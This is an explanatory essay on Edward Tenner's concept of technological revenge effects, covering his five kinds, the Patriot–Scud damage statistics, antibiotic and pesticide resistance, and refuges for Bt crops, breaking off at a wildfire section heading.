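# Revenge effects: when a technology produces the opposite of its intended result

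## What a revenge effect is, and the five kinds

A revenge effect is a consequence of a technology that works against the purpose people adopted it for. A new road has a revenge effect if it attracts enough extra traffic to bring back the old jams, and so does a safety device if it encourages risks that lead to accidents. Edward Tenner, an American historian and former science editor at Princeton University Press, named the idea in *Why Things Bite Back: Technology and the Revenge of Unintended Consequences* (1996), which draws its cases from medicine, the environment, agriculture, the office and sport. People who work on safety took up the idea, and PSNet's *In Conversation with… Edward Tenner, PhD* (2011), an interview on the US government's patient-safety website, introduces the book as a seminal work in their field.

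Tenner collected examples first and developed his theory later to fit them. In Invention & Technology's interview *Why Things Bite Back* (1997), he described keeping dozens of files of cuttings on things that intrigued him, including drivers who bought cars with antilock brakes and then drove faster, and offices that bought computers and used more paper. Collecting cases this way is good for noticing a pattern but not for finding out how common it is, since he would not have kept a file on a remedy that quietly worked.

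### Side effects and revenge effects

Tenner defined the term with an example from cancer treatment, which Merrill (1999) quotes in a review titled *Why Things Bite Back*. If a chemotherapy drug makes the patient bald, that is a side effect, because the drug still attacks the tumour. If it causes a second, equally lethal cancer, that is a revenge effect, because the patient took the drug to avoid dying of cancer.

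Many bad outcomes are not revenge effects. Carnegie Museums' *Doing Better, Feeling Worse* points out that a flat tyre is a breakdown, whereas roads that clog because driving is so convenient are a revenge effect. Harm to bystanders doesn't count either if the technology is still doing its job. The historian Jackson Lears, in *The Gremlin in the Machine*, gives the example of computers that put white-collar staff out of work. If the firm bought them to cut costs, and costs fell, this is not a revenge effect by Tenner's definition. It would be one if the remaining employees were too few or too demoralised to do the work.

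Burglar alarms show how hard the line can be to draw in practice. In Philadelphia in the early 1990s, automatic security systems sent the police 157,000 calls over three years, of which only 3,000, about one in fifty, were real. Answering the false alarms took the equivalent of 58 full-time officers. Tenner concluded only that the alarms "may have promoted crime elsewhere". Merrill accepts that the alarms made their owners safer. Whether the city as a whole was less safe depends on how much crime those 58 officers would have prevented on other duties, and on how many burglars the alarms scared away. The 3,000 real calls understate what the systems achieved, because a burglar who sees the alarm box and walks on generates no call.

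Definitions also differ on how much of the benefit has to disappear. Tenner described a revenge effect to PSNet as a result that "cancels out the reason for doing something". In Merrill's weaker version, the effects partly negate the advantage. IJFAB Blog's *The Revenge Effects of Electronic Medical Records* quotes a still weaker version from the book, in which a safety system has a revenge effect if it encourages enough extra risk-taking "that it helps cause accidents". A system that helped cause ten accidents while preventing a hundred could meet that definition. Much of the argument about whether technology "backfires" comes from people switching between these very different claims.

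### The five kinds

Tenner sorted revenge effects by what becomes of the original problem.

A rearranging effect moves a problem somewhere else. An air conditioner cools a building by pumping its heat into the street. Heat has less room to disperse underground, so air-conditioned subways raise platform temperatures by as much as 10°F (about 6°C), according to Publishers Weekly's review of *Why Things Bite Back*. Lears cites a larger case, in which the owners of smelters and power plants built tall chimneys in the 1970s to meet strict emission standards and caused acid rain hundreds of miles away.

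Repeating effects occur when making a task easier leads people to do it more, so they save little or no effort. Tenner's usual example is office paper, which forecasters had expected networked computers to abolish. He told Invention & Technology that the personal computer encouraged people to write longer documents but was a very inefficient way to read them, so people printed them out.

In a recomplicating effect, a device that simplifies a task ends up adding new steps, dependencies or required skills. Touch-tone telephones were faster to dial than rotary ones, but voice menus and extra dialling codes followed, and callers could then spend longer pressing buttons than they had once spent waiting for the dial to turn.

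A recongesting effect occurs when technology opens up new space and people promptly fill it. Ring roads are the standard example. A new road makes driving quicker, so more people drive and the queues return. Merrill also cites competition for radio spectrum and demand for internet bandwidth.

The last kind is the regenerating effect, in which a remedy multiplies or strengthens the problem it is meant to solve. Tenner called it "hydralike", after the mythical serpent that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off. The most damaging cases are in medicine and agriculture. His most dramatic case comes from a war, and it is worth following in detail because researchers later collected figures on it.

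### Patriot and the Scuds

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, inaccurate ballistic missiles with conventional warheads, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The United States deployed Patriot missiles to shoot them down. According to Merrill, Tenner claimed that Tel Aviv seems to have suffered more damage after the Patriots arrived, even though fewer Scuds came, possibly because a Patriot hitting a Scud produced more destructive debris than the Scud would have produced alone.

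Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives much the same thing in April 1991. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Scud-Buster's Effectiveness Questioned*, the 13 Scuds that came down around Tel Aviv before the Patriots were in place wounded 115 people and damaged 2,698 apartments. Afterwards, the Patriots intercepted 11 Scuds, and 168 people were wounded and 7,778 apartments damaged. The average rose from about 208 damaged apartments per missile to 707. Under questioning, Postol acknowledged that the assessment was purely speculative and that the data might count an apartment with broken windows the same as one destroyed.

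Two years later Fetter, Lewis and Gronlund (1993), in *Why were Casualties so low?*, reviewed the evidence for the whole of Israel. They mainly argued against the opposite claim, that low casualties proved Patriot's success. Of the 38 Scuds they counted, 11 fell before the first Patriot battery was working and 27 after. Injuries per missile rose from 4.7 to 6.6, and damaged apartments per missile rose from 254 to 334. Much of that damage was very light, however, and the number of apartments seriously damaged or destroyed per missile fell from 40 to 34. None of these differences is statistically significant. Only about ten warheads exploded in populated areas, so the averages depend heavily on whether a single warhead landed on an apartment block or an empty lot.

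A difference in warning time also weakens the before-and-after comparison. The 11 early missiles came in the first two attacks, before American satellites made a few minutes' warning possible. Israelis had more time to take cover in the later period, regardless of Patriot's effect.

Fetter and colleagues roughly estimated how many people the same Scuds would have killed with no Patriots in the way. They started from the German V-2 rockets that hit London in 1944 and 1945, which killed an average of 4.8 people each. Tel Aviv had about 1.6 times London's population density, and the Scud's smaller warhead had a lethal area 0.43 times as large, which gives 3.3 deaths per missile. Warning time roughly halves that, so the estimate for ten explosions is 16 deaths. The actual number was two. Fetter and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Israeli apartment buildings, whose reinforced concrete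 kept them from collapsing, and they think luck helped, though an admirer of Patriot could read the gap as lives saved.

So the statistics support neither story. The physical evidence counts more against Patriot. Early reports said it had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds across Israel and Saudi Arabia. By the time Fetter and colleagues wrote, the US Army was claiming success in 40% of the 17 engagements over Israel, or seven at most, with high confidence in about three. *Update to Lewis, Fetter, and Gronlund* (Lewis, 1994) then reported the Israeli Air Force's official assessment that Patriot had probably destroyed no Scud warheads in Israel, with one possible exception, and that eight Patriots had dived into the ground. An Israeli army spokesman acknowledged to Human Rights Watch that Patriots had caused some of the damage around Tel Aviv.

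If the Israeli assessment is right, Patriot may well have done slightly more physical harm than good there. But the harm would have come from missiles that intercepted almost nothing and sometimes fell on the people below, which is a simpler failure than the regenerating effect Tenner described, in which successful interceptions multiply the damage. That effect remains unproven.

### From acute problems to chronic ones

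Tenner argues more broadly that modern technology is good at dealing with sudden, concentrated dangers, but that its solutions tend to leave behind slow, scattered ones that are harder to fix. In the 1920s, refrigerators could explode. Fluorocarbons removed that danger but damaged the ozone layer and warmed the climate. Theatres hung asbestos curtains to protect audiences from fire, but asbestos turned out to cause cancer. Tenner thought the steady seepage of petroleum from small storage tanks was a more serious problem than any of the great oil spills.

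The pattern is plausible, but many of the examples are not revenge effects by his own definition. The British writer Francis Spufford, in the London Review of Books' *Why Things Bite Back*, retells the case of severe head injuries in the United States. In the late 1970s, rapid evacuation methods learned in Vietnam, together with a federal programme, sharply cut the number of people who died before reaching hospital. As a result, many more people with severe brain damage needed daily care. That is a heavy burden, but it arose because the effort achieved its purpose of keeping injured people alive.

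Chronic harms are also harder to see. A boiler explosion is obvious, but Tenner told Invention & Technology that it takes statistics and long-term studies to establish that a device is slowly injuring its users, and people then argue about the statistics. He thought this was one reason people in rich countries feel uneasy even though they live longer and more safely than their ancestors did.

Tenner is nevertheless a guarded optimist. Disasters provoke reform, as when the sinking of the Titanic led to better communication and navigation in the North Atlantic. People who notice a revenge effect become more vigilant, which limits it. He also believed that engineers were learning to replace brute force with finesse. He told PSNet that seat belts do reduce deaths and injuries, and he disagreed with the risk analysts who think that people always cancel out a safety measure by behaving more dangerously.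 He also rejected the strong form of the precautionary principle, which forbids anything new until someone has shown it to be harmless, saying that trying to prevent every revenge effect has revenge effects of its own.

His best evidence for that last point is a failed prediction from the 19th century. When railways introduced signal lights, opponents argued that engine drivers would watch the lights and neglect their own senses. Readers of *Why Things Bite Back* learn to make this kind of argument, and Tenner noted that critics have used it against all kinds of systems that people now take for granted.

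Tenner's optimism is harder to share about chronic problems than about disasters, because leaking tanks mostly do not mobilise people the way shipwrecks do. As Spufford notes, Tenner himself concedes that chronic problems offer little local incentive for a solution.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Before Tenner, the sociologist Robert K. Merton published the classic paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action in 1936. Merton's category is wider than Tenner's because unanticipated consequences can be welcome. In a letter in Invention & Technology's *When Readers Bite Back* (1997), Eugene Rosa accused Tenner of neglecting the welcome ones.

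The social critic Ivan Illich came closer in the 1970s with the word "counterproductivity", which he used in *Medical Nemesis* for cases where an institution takes away from society the very things it exists to provide. He distinguished this from a negative externality, which is a harm that falls on other people. Cars impose externalities on a city through noise, dirt and collisions, but they are counterproductive when they reduce mobility itself, as when heavy traffic pushes people who used to cycle to work off the road. Illich thought that professional and industrial help makes people more capable up to a certain intensity, beyond which they lose the ability to look after themselves. He doubted that anyone could find the right balance between help and self-reliance by measurement, because counts of graduates or medical procedures leave out what people learn or heal on their own.

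Sam Sieber, an American sociologist, wrote the most systematic of these earlier works. In "Regressive Intervention in Contemporary Theory and Research", a chapter of his book *Fatal Remedies* (1981), he argued that social science had paid too little attention to interventions with "reverse effects". The book's table of contents lists seven mechanisms by which a social programme can produce them: functional disruption, exploitation, goal displacement, provocation, classification, overcommitment and placation. Sieber was looking for the causes of the damage, whereas Tenner's five kinds describe what it looks like.

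### Which purpose, and compared with what?

Spufford admired much of Tenner's book, but he made two objections that anyone who uses the term has to meet.

Whether something counts as a revenge effect depends on which intention you name. Tenner says that better equipment and sports medicine have made some sports more boring. This is a revenge effect only if the equipment was meant to make sport more interesting. If it was meant to help players win, it worked, and the boredom is a side effect.

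He is right about this, so a claim that a technology backfired needs a stated purpose, preferably one on record before the results came in, as well as a population and a period. It also needs a counterfactual, meaning an estimate of what would have happened without the technology. If the purpose of the Philadelphia alarms was to prevent burglary, they probably helped their owners over those three years, compared with owning no alarm. Nobody knows whether they helped the city as a whole, compared with a Philadelphia that had no automatic alarms and 58 more officers available. These answers don't contradict each other because they concern different populations and counterfactuals.

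This will not settle whose purpose should count, but it makes explicit a disagreement that the word "revenge" obscures. Managers and clerks, for example, may want different things from the same office computer.

Once these things are fixed, the size of the effect becomes a number. The offset is the share of a remedy's expected gain that is lost to reactions it sets off:

offset = 1 − (actual gain ÷ expected gain)

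Both gains are measured against what would have happened without the technology. Tenner's chemotherapy example illustrates this, here with invented figures. Suppose that 50 of every 100 patients would die of cancer within twenty years without the drug, and that the drug should save 20 of them by acting on the original tumours. The expected gain is 20 lives. The table shows what happens as the drug causes more second cancers.

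| Deaths from second cancers | Total cancer deaths | Actual gain | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 0% |
| 5 | 35 | 15 | 25% |
| 20 | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| 24 | 54 | −4 | 120% |

With five such deaths, the drug has a revenge effect in Tenner's sense. It is still well worth taking because 15 more people survive than would have without it, though doctors hoped for more. At 20 deaths, the treatment has no net benefit. Only the bottom row shows a reversal, an offset above 100%, where patients would have done better without the drug. The measured offset also depends on how long researchers count deaths. If they stop after five years and the second cancers take ten to appear, they will report an offset of zero in every case.

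A reversal is in one respect easier to establish than a partial offset, because you only need to show that the outcome was worse than it would have been without the technology. To say that a remedy lost 25% of its benefit, you also need a trustworthy figure for the expected gain. This makes the formula easy to abuse. If the maker's promises were inflated, the shortfall will look like a reaction to the device, even though the device never worked as advertised. For example, comparing the early praise for the Patriot missile with the Israeli Air Force's assessment gives an offset of nearly 100%, but hardly any of it was due to a reaction.

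### No single mechanism

Spufford also objects that Tenner never identifies a general mechanism. The mechanism is clear for pests, because spraying a field gives an enormous advantage to any insect that can survive the spray. Faulty software in a telephone exchange gets no such "reproductive prize" for malfunctioning, so it is unclear why the insect and the telephone exchange should count as examples of the same thing.

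Tenner comes closest to identifying a common cause with the idea of a tightly coupled system, whose parts affect each other quickly and in ways that are hard to trace. Lears gives two of Tenner's examples. Lifeguards can clear a crowded beach when a storm approaches, but in a packed stadium full of gates and turnstiles, one person's fall can start a fatal crush. On an airliner, a coffeemaker heated concealed wires and turned a routine short circuit into a forced landing. Tight coupling helps explain why people fail to foresee trouble, but not why the trouble works against the remedy's purpose, which is what distinguishes a revenge effect from an ordinary accident.

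Revenge effects seem to have no general mechanism. Tenner's five kinds group cases by outcome rather than by cause. The regenerating kind, for example, includes both falling missile debris and pesticide-resistant insects, which have no cause in common. Revenge effects arise through several separate mechanisms. A remedy can kill off the weak and leave the resistant to breed, suppress small events until a large one builds up, draw people and property into the path of a hazard, encourage those it protects to take more risks, or create work and complexity of its own. Each mechanism needs its own evidence, and a strong case for one does little to support the others.

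## Remedies that breed resistance: antibiotics and pesticides

Antibiotics and pesticides kill organisms that vary and reproduce, so each use leaves a population with a larger share of organisms that can survive it. Spufford, in the London Review of Books, found this mechanism clear.

### How a drug selects for resistance

Mutations, which are copying errors in DNA, occasionally produce a bacterium that a particular antibiotic can't kill. These errors occur whether or not anyone takes the drug, but without the drug they give the bacterium no advantage, so resistant bacteria stay rare. When a person takes the drug, it kills the susceptible bacteria, and the resistant ones multiply in the space left behind and pass on their resistance.

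The arithmetic is easiest to follow in odds, the number of resistant cells divided by the number of susceptible ones. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, one in a million of them resistant, and each course of an antibiotic kills 99.9% of the susceptible cells and none of the resistant ones. Between courses, the bacteria grow back to about a billion.

| Stage | Resistant cells | Susceptible cells | Odds of resistance |
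|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| After the first course | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 to 1,000 |
| After regrowth | 1 million | 1 billion | 1 to 1,000 |
| After the second course | 1 million | 1 million | 1 to 1 |

The first course looks like a complete success. It removes 99.9% of the bacteria, and a laboratory that tested a hundred of the survivors would probably find no resistance. But the odds have risen a thousandfold, and the second course raises them a thousandfold again. After a third, resistant cells would outnumber susceptible ones by a thousand to one. In general, if a fraction *s* of the susceptible cells survives each course, then

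odds after *n* courses = starting odds × (1/*s*)ⁿ

Real infections usually end better than in this calculation because the immune system kills the few remaining cells. The calculation applies more closely to bacteria that live harmlessly in the gut, which the drug also attacks but the body doesn't try to clear. These bacteria can later cause an infection elsewhere or pass their resistance to more dangerous bacteria.

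Resistant cells often grow more slowly than susceptible ones when no drug is present. The altered protein may work less well, or the extra gene may take energy to maintain. Biologists call this disadvantage a fitness cost. If resistant cells leave a fraction *c* fewer descendants in each generation, the odds that a cell is resistant shrink by a factor of (1 − *c*) per generation between courses. If *c* is 10%, it takes about 66 generations to undo the thousandfold rise from a single course, or about two months if the bacteria divide once a day. If *c* is 1%, it takes almost 700 generations, or nearly two years at the same rate. If *c* is zero, the rise is never undone. Bacteria can also pick up further mutations that remove the handicap while keeping the resistance.

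In one experiment, 60 volunteers took a short course of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin while researchers tracked resistance in their gut bacteria. In most volunteers, the resistance that evolved had not reversed after 70 days, according to *Drug resistance reversal* (Pennings, 2026), a review of attempts to reduce resistance.

Bacteria can acquire resistance from one another as well as by mutation. Many resistance genes sit on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that one cell can copy into another. *Molecular Characterisation of Trimethoprim Resistance in Escherichia coli and Klebsiella pneumoniae* (Brolund, Sundqvist and colleagues, 2010) describes how integrons, stretches of DNA usually located on plasmids, can take in resistance genes, release them and switch them on. A susceptible cell that receives a plasmid carrying resistance genes can become resistant in one step. If the plasmid carries resistance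 genes for several drugs, using any one of those drugs preserves resistance to all of them, which microbiologists call co-selection.

Patients then pass resistant bacteria to each other. *Macrolide- and Telithromycin-resistant Streptococcus pyogenes, Belgium, 1999–2003* (Malhotra-Kumar, Lammens and colleagues, 2005) found that 13% of 3,866 samples of the bacterium that causes strep throat resisted macrolides, a common family of antibiotics. Just five clones (groups of nearly identical bacteria with a common ancestor) accounted for 59% of the resistant samples. Much of the resistance had evidently spread from person to person rather than evolving afresh in each patient. People can therefore catch a resistant infection without ever having taken the drug.

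### How many people resistance kills

The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025) draws on laboratory results from national health systems, covering more than 23 million confirmed infections. One in six infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotic treatment, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a news release carried by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. More than 55% of *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a frequent cause of bloodstream infections, resisted the first-choice drugs. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the antibiotics that WHO monitored. The figures are least reliable where the problem is probably worst, since 48% of countries sent no data for 2023 and about half of those that did lacked the systems to produce reliable numbers.

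A percentage of resistant infections is not a death toll. For that, the most comprehensive source is the Global Burden of Disease project, an international effort to estimate what people die of in every country. Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*, calculated two figures for 2021, using two different counterfactuals:

- 1.14 million deaths were *attributable* to resistance. These people would have lived if every resistant infection had been an otherwise equivalent susceptible one.
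- 4.71 million deaths were *associated* with resistance. These people would have lived if they had not had the resistant infection at all.

The second figure includes the first. Of every four people who died with a resistant infection, roughly three would have died even if the drugs had worked normally, because bloodstream infections and pneumonia kill many patients who receive the right antibiotic. When news reports give the larger number as the death toll of resistance, most of the deaths included are ones that resistance did not cause.

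Naghavi and colleagues forecast 1.91 million deaths attributable to resistance and 8.22 million associated with it in 2050. The attributable deaths would be a large increase, though far below the 10 million a year that a much-cited British review projected in 2016. Most of the increase comes from a larger and older population. The attributable death rate fell from 19.8 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 14.5 in 2021, and is forecast to reach 20.4 in 2050, close to its 1990 level.

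The fall happened even though resistance kept spreading. Naghavi and colleagues separated the causes of change in associated deaths between 1990 and 2019. Growing resistance alone would have added 675,000 deaths a year, while the falling death rate from sepsis, the organ failure that severe infections cause, would alone have reduced them by 3.09 million. Much of that improvement was in young children, whom vaccines and clean water protected from infections in general. Attributable deaths fell by 60% among children under five between 1990 and 2021, but rose by nearly 90% among people aged 70 and over.

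### How many people antibiotics save

The 1.14 million figure comes from comparing the real world with one in which antibiotics always work. Finding out whether antibiotics have backfired would require a comparison with a world that has no antibiotics.

The best causal evidence concerns the sulfa drugs, introduced in the 1930s, a few years before penicillin. Jayachandran, Lleras-Muney and Smith (2010), in *Modern Medicine and the Twentieth Century Decline in Mortality*, compared American deaths from diseases that sulfa drugs could treat with deaths from diseases they could not. This excludes the effect of general improvements in health, provided they would have affected both groups of diseases equally. Between 1937 and 1943 the drugs cut deaths in childbirth by 24 to 36%, from pneumonia by 17 to 32% and from scarlet fever by 52 to 65%. An earlier version of the paper, *Modern Medicine and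 the 20th Century Decline in Mortality*, put the gain in life expectancy at 0.4 to 0.8 years.

Later antibiotics did more. *The future of antibiotics* conservatively estimates that they save 25 of every 100 patients who catch pneumonia outside hospital and 75 of every 100 with endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining.

For the population as a whole, there are only before-and-after figures. Bacterial infections killed some 280,000 to 300,000 Americans a year in the early 1930s and fewer than 95,000 in 1952, according to *The Age of Phage*. The US population grew from around 125 million to 157 million over that time, so the death rate fell from roughly 230 per 100,000 to about 60. *Small-Molecule Antibiotic Drug Development* points out that sanitation and living standards were improving at the same time, so antibiotics don't explain the whole decline.

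If antibiotics caused only a third of that fall, which is a cautious assumption, they saved about 57 lives a year per 100,000 people. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that in today's high-income countries, 11.4 deaths per 100,000 are attributable to resistance and 50.7 are associated with it. Even the larger figure is below the cautious estimate of lives saved. The attributable deaths equal between a fifteenth and a fifth of the lives antibiotics save, depending on how much of the old decline they caused. This is a crude comparison between a young population in 1952 and an old one in 2021, but the error would have to be enormous for resistance to be killing more people than antibiotics save.

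Poorer countries suffer more from resistance, but they also suffer more from a lack of access to antibiotics. Naghavi and colleagues estimate that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050. A steady supply of new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria, the group that includes *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, would prevent 11 million. The larger figure doesn't separate the effect of antibiotics from that of other care, but it makes it hard to argue that the world would be better off without antibiotics.

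### Does resistance count as a revenge effect?

Antibiotic resistance is a revenge effect by Tenner's definition. It is the kind he calls regenerating, because the remedy strengthens the problem it attacks. But the bacteria become stronger only in their ability to survive the drug. A patient with a fully resistant infection is in roughly the same position as patients in 1930, before antibiotics were available, so resistance cancels the drug's benefit but doesn't leave the patient worse off than if the drug had never existed.

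In *Clinical relevance of laboratory-reported antibiotic resistance in acute uncomplicated urinary tract infection*, McNulty, Richards and colleagues measured how resistance affects patients with a mild illness. They followed 497 women whose doctors had prescribed trimethoprim, a common antibiotic, before knowing whether the bacteria were resistant. Women with resistant bacteria typically had symptoms for seven days, compared with four for the others, and went back to the doctor more often. Because the study compared women in whom the drug failed with women in whom it worked, it gives no reason to think that those with resistant infections would have recovered sooner without it.

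Resistance could still leave people worse off than they would be without antibiotics if resistant strains were deadlier than the ones they displaced, or if they caused additional infections instead of only replacing susceptible ones. The attributable figure is based on the assumption that every resistant infection replaces a susceptible one, while the associated figure counts every resistant infection as an additional one. The true figure is probably between the two, and in rich countries even the higher one is too low to outweigh the benefits of antibiotics.

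Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of resistance in his Nobel lecture in December 1945. *Penicillin* (Fleming, 1945) describes a hypothetical man who treats his own sore throat with too little of the drug, breeds resistant bacteria and passes them to his wife, who dies because penicillin no longer works against them. Fleming was right about the essentials, including that the victim need not be the person who misused the drug. However, he blamed doses too small to kill the bacteria, and the worked example above shows that a full dose also selects for resistance. Because resistance was predicted, it is a revenge effect but not one of Merton's unanticipated consequences. People kept using the drugs knowing the danger, and they were right to, given how many lives were at stake, although they could have wasted fewer doses.

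### *Clostridioides difficile*

Antibiotics sometimes leave a patient worse off than no treatment would, most commonly through a different infection. *Clostridioides difficile* is a bacterium that survives as tough spores and causes anything from mild diarrhoea to fatal inflammation of the bowel. In a healthy gut, other bacteria keep it in check. Antibiotics are thought to remove those protective bacteria and make it easier for the spores to germinate, according to *The Magnitude and Duration of Clostridium difficile Infection Risk*. Resistant bacteria also benefit when a drug removes their competitors, but *C. difficile* may have had nothing to do with the original illness.

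*Clostridioides difficile* causes about half a million infections and 30,000 deaths a year in the United States, and antibiotic use is the most important risk factor, according to *Balancing act of cytokines in controlling the severity of Clostridioides difficile infection*. The death rate is about nine per 100,000 people, not far below the rate that Naghavi and colleagues attribute to resistance in high-income countries.

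Not all of these deaths are due to antibiotics, and many of the patients were already very ill. Reacher, Verlander and colleagues (2016), in *Excess Mortality Attributable to Clostridium difficile and Risk Factors for Infection*, tried to allow for this by comparing 100 infected patients at an English hospital with 98 uninfected ones and adjusting for factors such as age and sex. Over the following five to eight years, the infected patients had a 51% higher risk of death. With so few patients, the true figure could plausibly be between 5% and 119%.

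This closely resembles Tenner's chemotherapy example, in which the treatment for one deadly disease causes another. Whether it amounts to a reversal depends on why the patient took the drug. If antibiotics save 25 of every 100 people with pneumonia, and *C. difficile* then killed one of the hundred (an invented figure), that death would offset 4% of the lives saved. Someone who takes an antibiotic for a cold, which a virus causes, can expect no benefit, so any serious *C. difficile* infection is a net harm.

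The risk of *C. difficile* infection varies widely between antibiotics, so doctors can lower it without withholding treatment. *Antibiotic Exposure Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Preceding Clostridioides difficile Infection* lists clindamycin, the later cephalosporins and the fluoroquinolones as high-risk, and tetracyclines as traditionally among the safer choices.

### Does using less bring the drugs back?

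If resistance makes bacteria less fit when the drug is absent, using the drug less should let susceptible bacteria recover. Governments and doctors have tried this many times, and the results have varied widely.

Finland is the best-known case of successfully reducing antibiotic resistance. After resistance to the macrolide erythromycin rose among strep throat bacteria in the early 1990s, Finland issued national guidelines for doctors to prescribe macrolides less. *The effect of changes in the consumption of macrolide antibiotics* (Seppälä, Klaukka and colleagues, 1997) reports that use fell from 2.40 to 1.38 daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants in one year and stayed low. Resistance then halved over four years.

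The best-known disappointing result comes from Kronoberg, a county in southern Sweden, where doctors cut their use of trimethoprim by 85% for two years from October 2004. Brolund and colleagues, who ran the trial, called the effect on resistance in *E. coli* "disappointingly marginal". They offer two explanations. Resistance to trimethoprim put the bacteria at very little disadvantage in laboratory tests. And 78% of the trimethoprim-resistant *E. coli* also resisted ampicillin, so ampicillin use still selected for trimethoprim resistance.

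Britain cut its use of sulfonamides, the modern name for sulfa drugs, even more deeply, but resistance in London rose slightly, according to *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)*. Pennings has collected many other cases, including several in which authorities stopped a particular use altogether.

| Place and drug | What changed | Resistance before | Resistance after |
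|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, macrolides | Use fell by about 40% | 16.5% (1992) | 8.6% (1996) |
| Kronoberg, trimethoprim | Use fell by 85% for two years | | Marginal change |
| Britain, sulfonamides | Prescriptions fell from about 3 million to 77,000 a year | 39.2% (1991) | 45.8% (1999) |
| Denmark, avoparcin in chickens | Ban in 1995 | About 75% | 0 to 5% within a few years |
| China, colistin in pigs | Ban in 2017 | Nearly 50% (2015) | Below 5% (2018) |
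| Vietnam, piperaquine for malaria | Replaced as the standard drug in 2020 | Above 80% | Near zero in 18 months |

These results are less clear than they look. Finland had no comparison region, and the Belgian clones are a reason for caution, because if a few strains carry most of the resistance, a country's rate can fall when one of them dies out by chance. *Antimicrobial Drug Use and Macrolide-Resistant Streptococcus pyogenes, Belgium* reports that macrolide resistance in the same bacterium fell from 13.5% to 3.3% between 1999 and 2006, while the mix of resistant strains changed considerably. In Chinese pigs, colistin resistance was already lower in 2016, the year before the ban. Pennings chose mainly success stories and warns that failures may never be published.

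Even so, restraint can work. The strongest evidence is from malaria. Malawi stopped using chloroquine in 1993, and over the next ten years its malaria parasites went from widely resistant to susceptible again. The same happened in other countries in southern and eastern Africa. Parasites resistant to piperaquine vanished much faster, probably because that resistance harms them more. Resistance to the drug combination that replaced chloroquine in many countries has mostly persisted, perhaps because it does the parasite little harm, or because people still take that combination as a preventive.

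Pennings's list of conditions for reducing resistance by cutting antibiotic use explains why results differ so much. Resistance must put bacteria at a disadvantage that further mutations have not removed. Antibiotic use must actually fall, without informal sales or farm use sustaining selection for resistance. Resistant strains must not keep arriving from neighbouring areas, and the resistance gene must not share a plasmid with other genes that the bacteria still need. Kronoberg failed to meet at least the first and last of these conditions.

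A fall in resistance also doesn't make a drug as effective as it was when new. If a ban brings resistance down to one cell in twenty, and doctors or farmers then go back to using the drug as before, selection starts from that level rather than from the one in a million in the worked example.

Sometimes the right response to resistance is to use more drugs at once. If one cell in a million resists drug A and, independently, one in a million resists drug B, only one in a trillion resists both, and an infection of a billion cells will usually contain none that do. Doctors therefore treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at the same time. After HIV treatment moved to three-drug combinations in the mid-1990s, resistance evolved in far fewer patients. In New York City's tuberculosis outbreak of the early 1990s, nearly a fifth of cases were resistant to multiple drugs. The city paid case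 workers to visit patients daily and watch them take their pills, so that fewer stopped treatment early, and it improved infection control in hospitals and at its main jail. Tuberculosis cases fell, and resistant cases fell faster than the rest.

### Refuges for insects

Farmers face the same problem with insects, and one of the most ingenious answers to it involves deliberately leaving some pests alive.

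Since 1996 farmers have planted cotton, maize and other crops that carry genes from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, and make their own insecticide. Bt toxins kill certain pests and do little or no harm to most other organisms. The crops let farmers spray less, which spares the predators that eat pests. Broad-spectrum sprays can kill those predators and let pests multiply, much as antibiotics can kill the gut bacteria that keep *C. difficile* in check.

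But a field in which every plant is poisonous selects very strongly for insects that can survive the poison. The standard defence is a refuge, an area of ordinary plants nearby where susceptible insects can live and breed. Suppose resistance is recessive, so an insect survives on a Bt crop only if it inherits a resistance gene from both parents. If one gene copy in a thousand is the resistant version, one insect in a million has two. Out of ten million larvae on the crop, ten survive. Without a refuge, they can mate only with each other, and all their offspring are resistant. If a refuge supplies 10,000 susceptible adults, nearly every survivor mates with a susceptible insect. Their offspring inherit a single copy of the gene, and the crop kills them.

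That last step works only if the plants make enough toxin to kill insects that carry one copy of the resistance gene, as *Early Warning of Cotton Bollworm Resistance Associated with Intensive Planting* explains. Resistant insects must also be rare, and the refuge must be close enough for resistant and refuge insects to meet. Where one copy is enough for survival, the refuge can only dilute resistance, but *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm* suggests that even this helps.

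Refuges have delayed resistance but have not stopped it. Cases in which insects evolved enough resistance to cause practical problems for farmers rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020. Those cases involved 11 pest species in seven countries, according to *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance*. This count doesn't show how many cases refuges prevented, and farmers planted more than a billion hectares of Bt crops between 1996 and 2019, which gave resistance many opportunities to evolve. Refuges also don't fully explain the delays, since resistance came later where it was incomplete or carried a fitness cost.

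As with antibiotics, resistance usually reduces the benefit of Bt crops. A farmer whose Bt cotton no longer kills bollworms has to go back to spraying. The harder problem is getting farmers to accept losses in order to delay resistance. A farmer who plants a refuge of non-Bt cotton loses some of the crop, but the susceptible insects it produces also slow resistance in neighbours' fields. Each farmer therefore does best by planting Bt everywhere and relying on everyone else's refuges, so many countries have made rules to preserve the benefits of Bt crops.

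## Putting out small fires and leaving the large ones

Firefighters, like antibiotics, easily stop mild cases but rarely stop extreme ones. Unlike bacteria, wildfires don't breed, so firefighting can't make them resistant. Still, many foresters blame the severity of recent fires in the western United States partly on a century of successful firefighting. Two mechanisms could be at work. One is that firefighting leaves more fuel for later fires. The other is only a change in which fires remain to burn, which can't by itself make the total damage worse.

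### From the 1910 fires to the 10 a.m. rule

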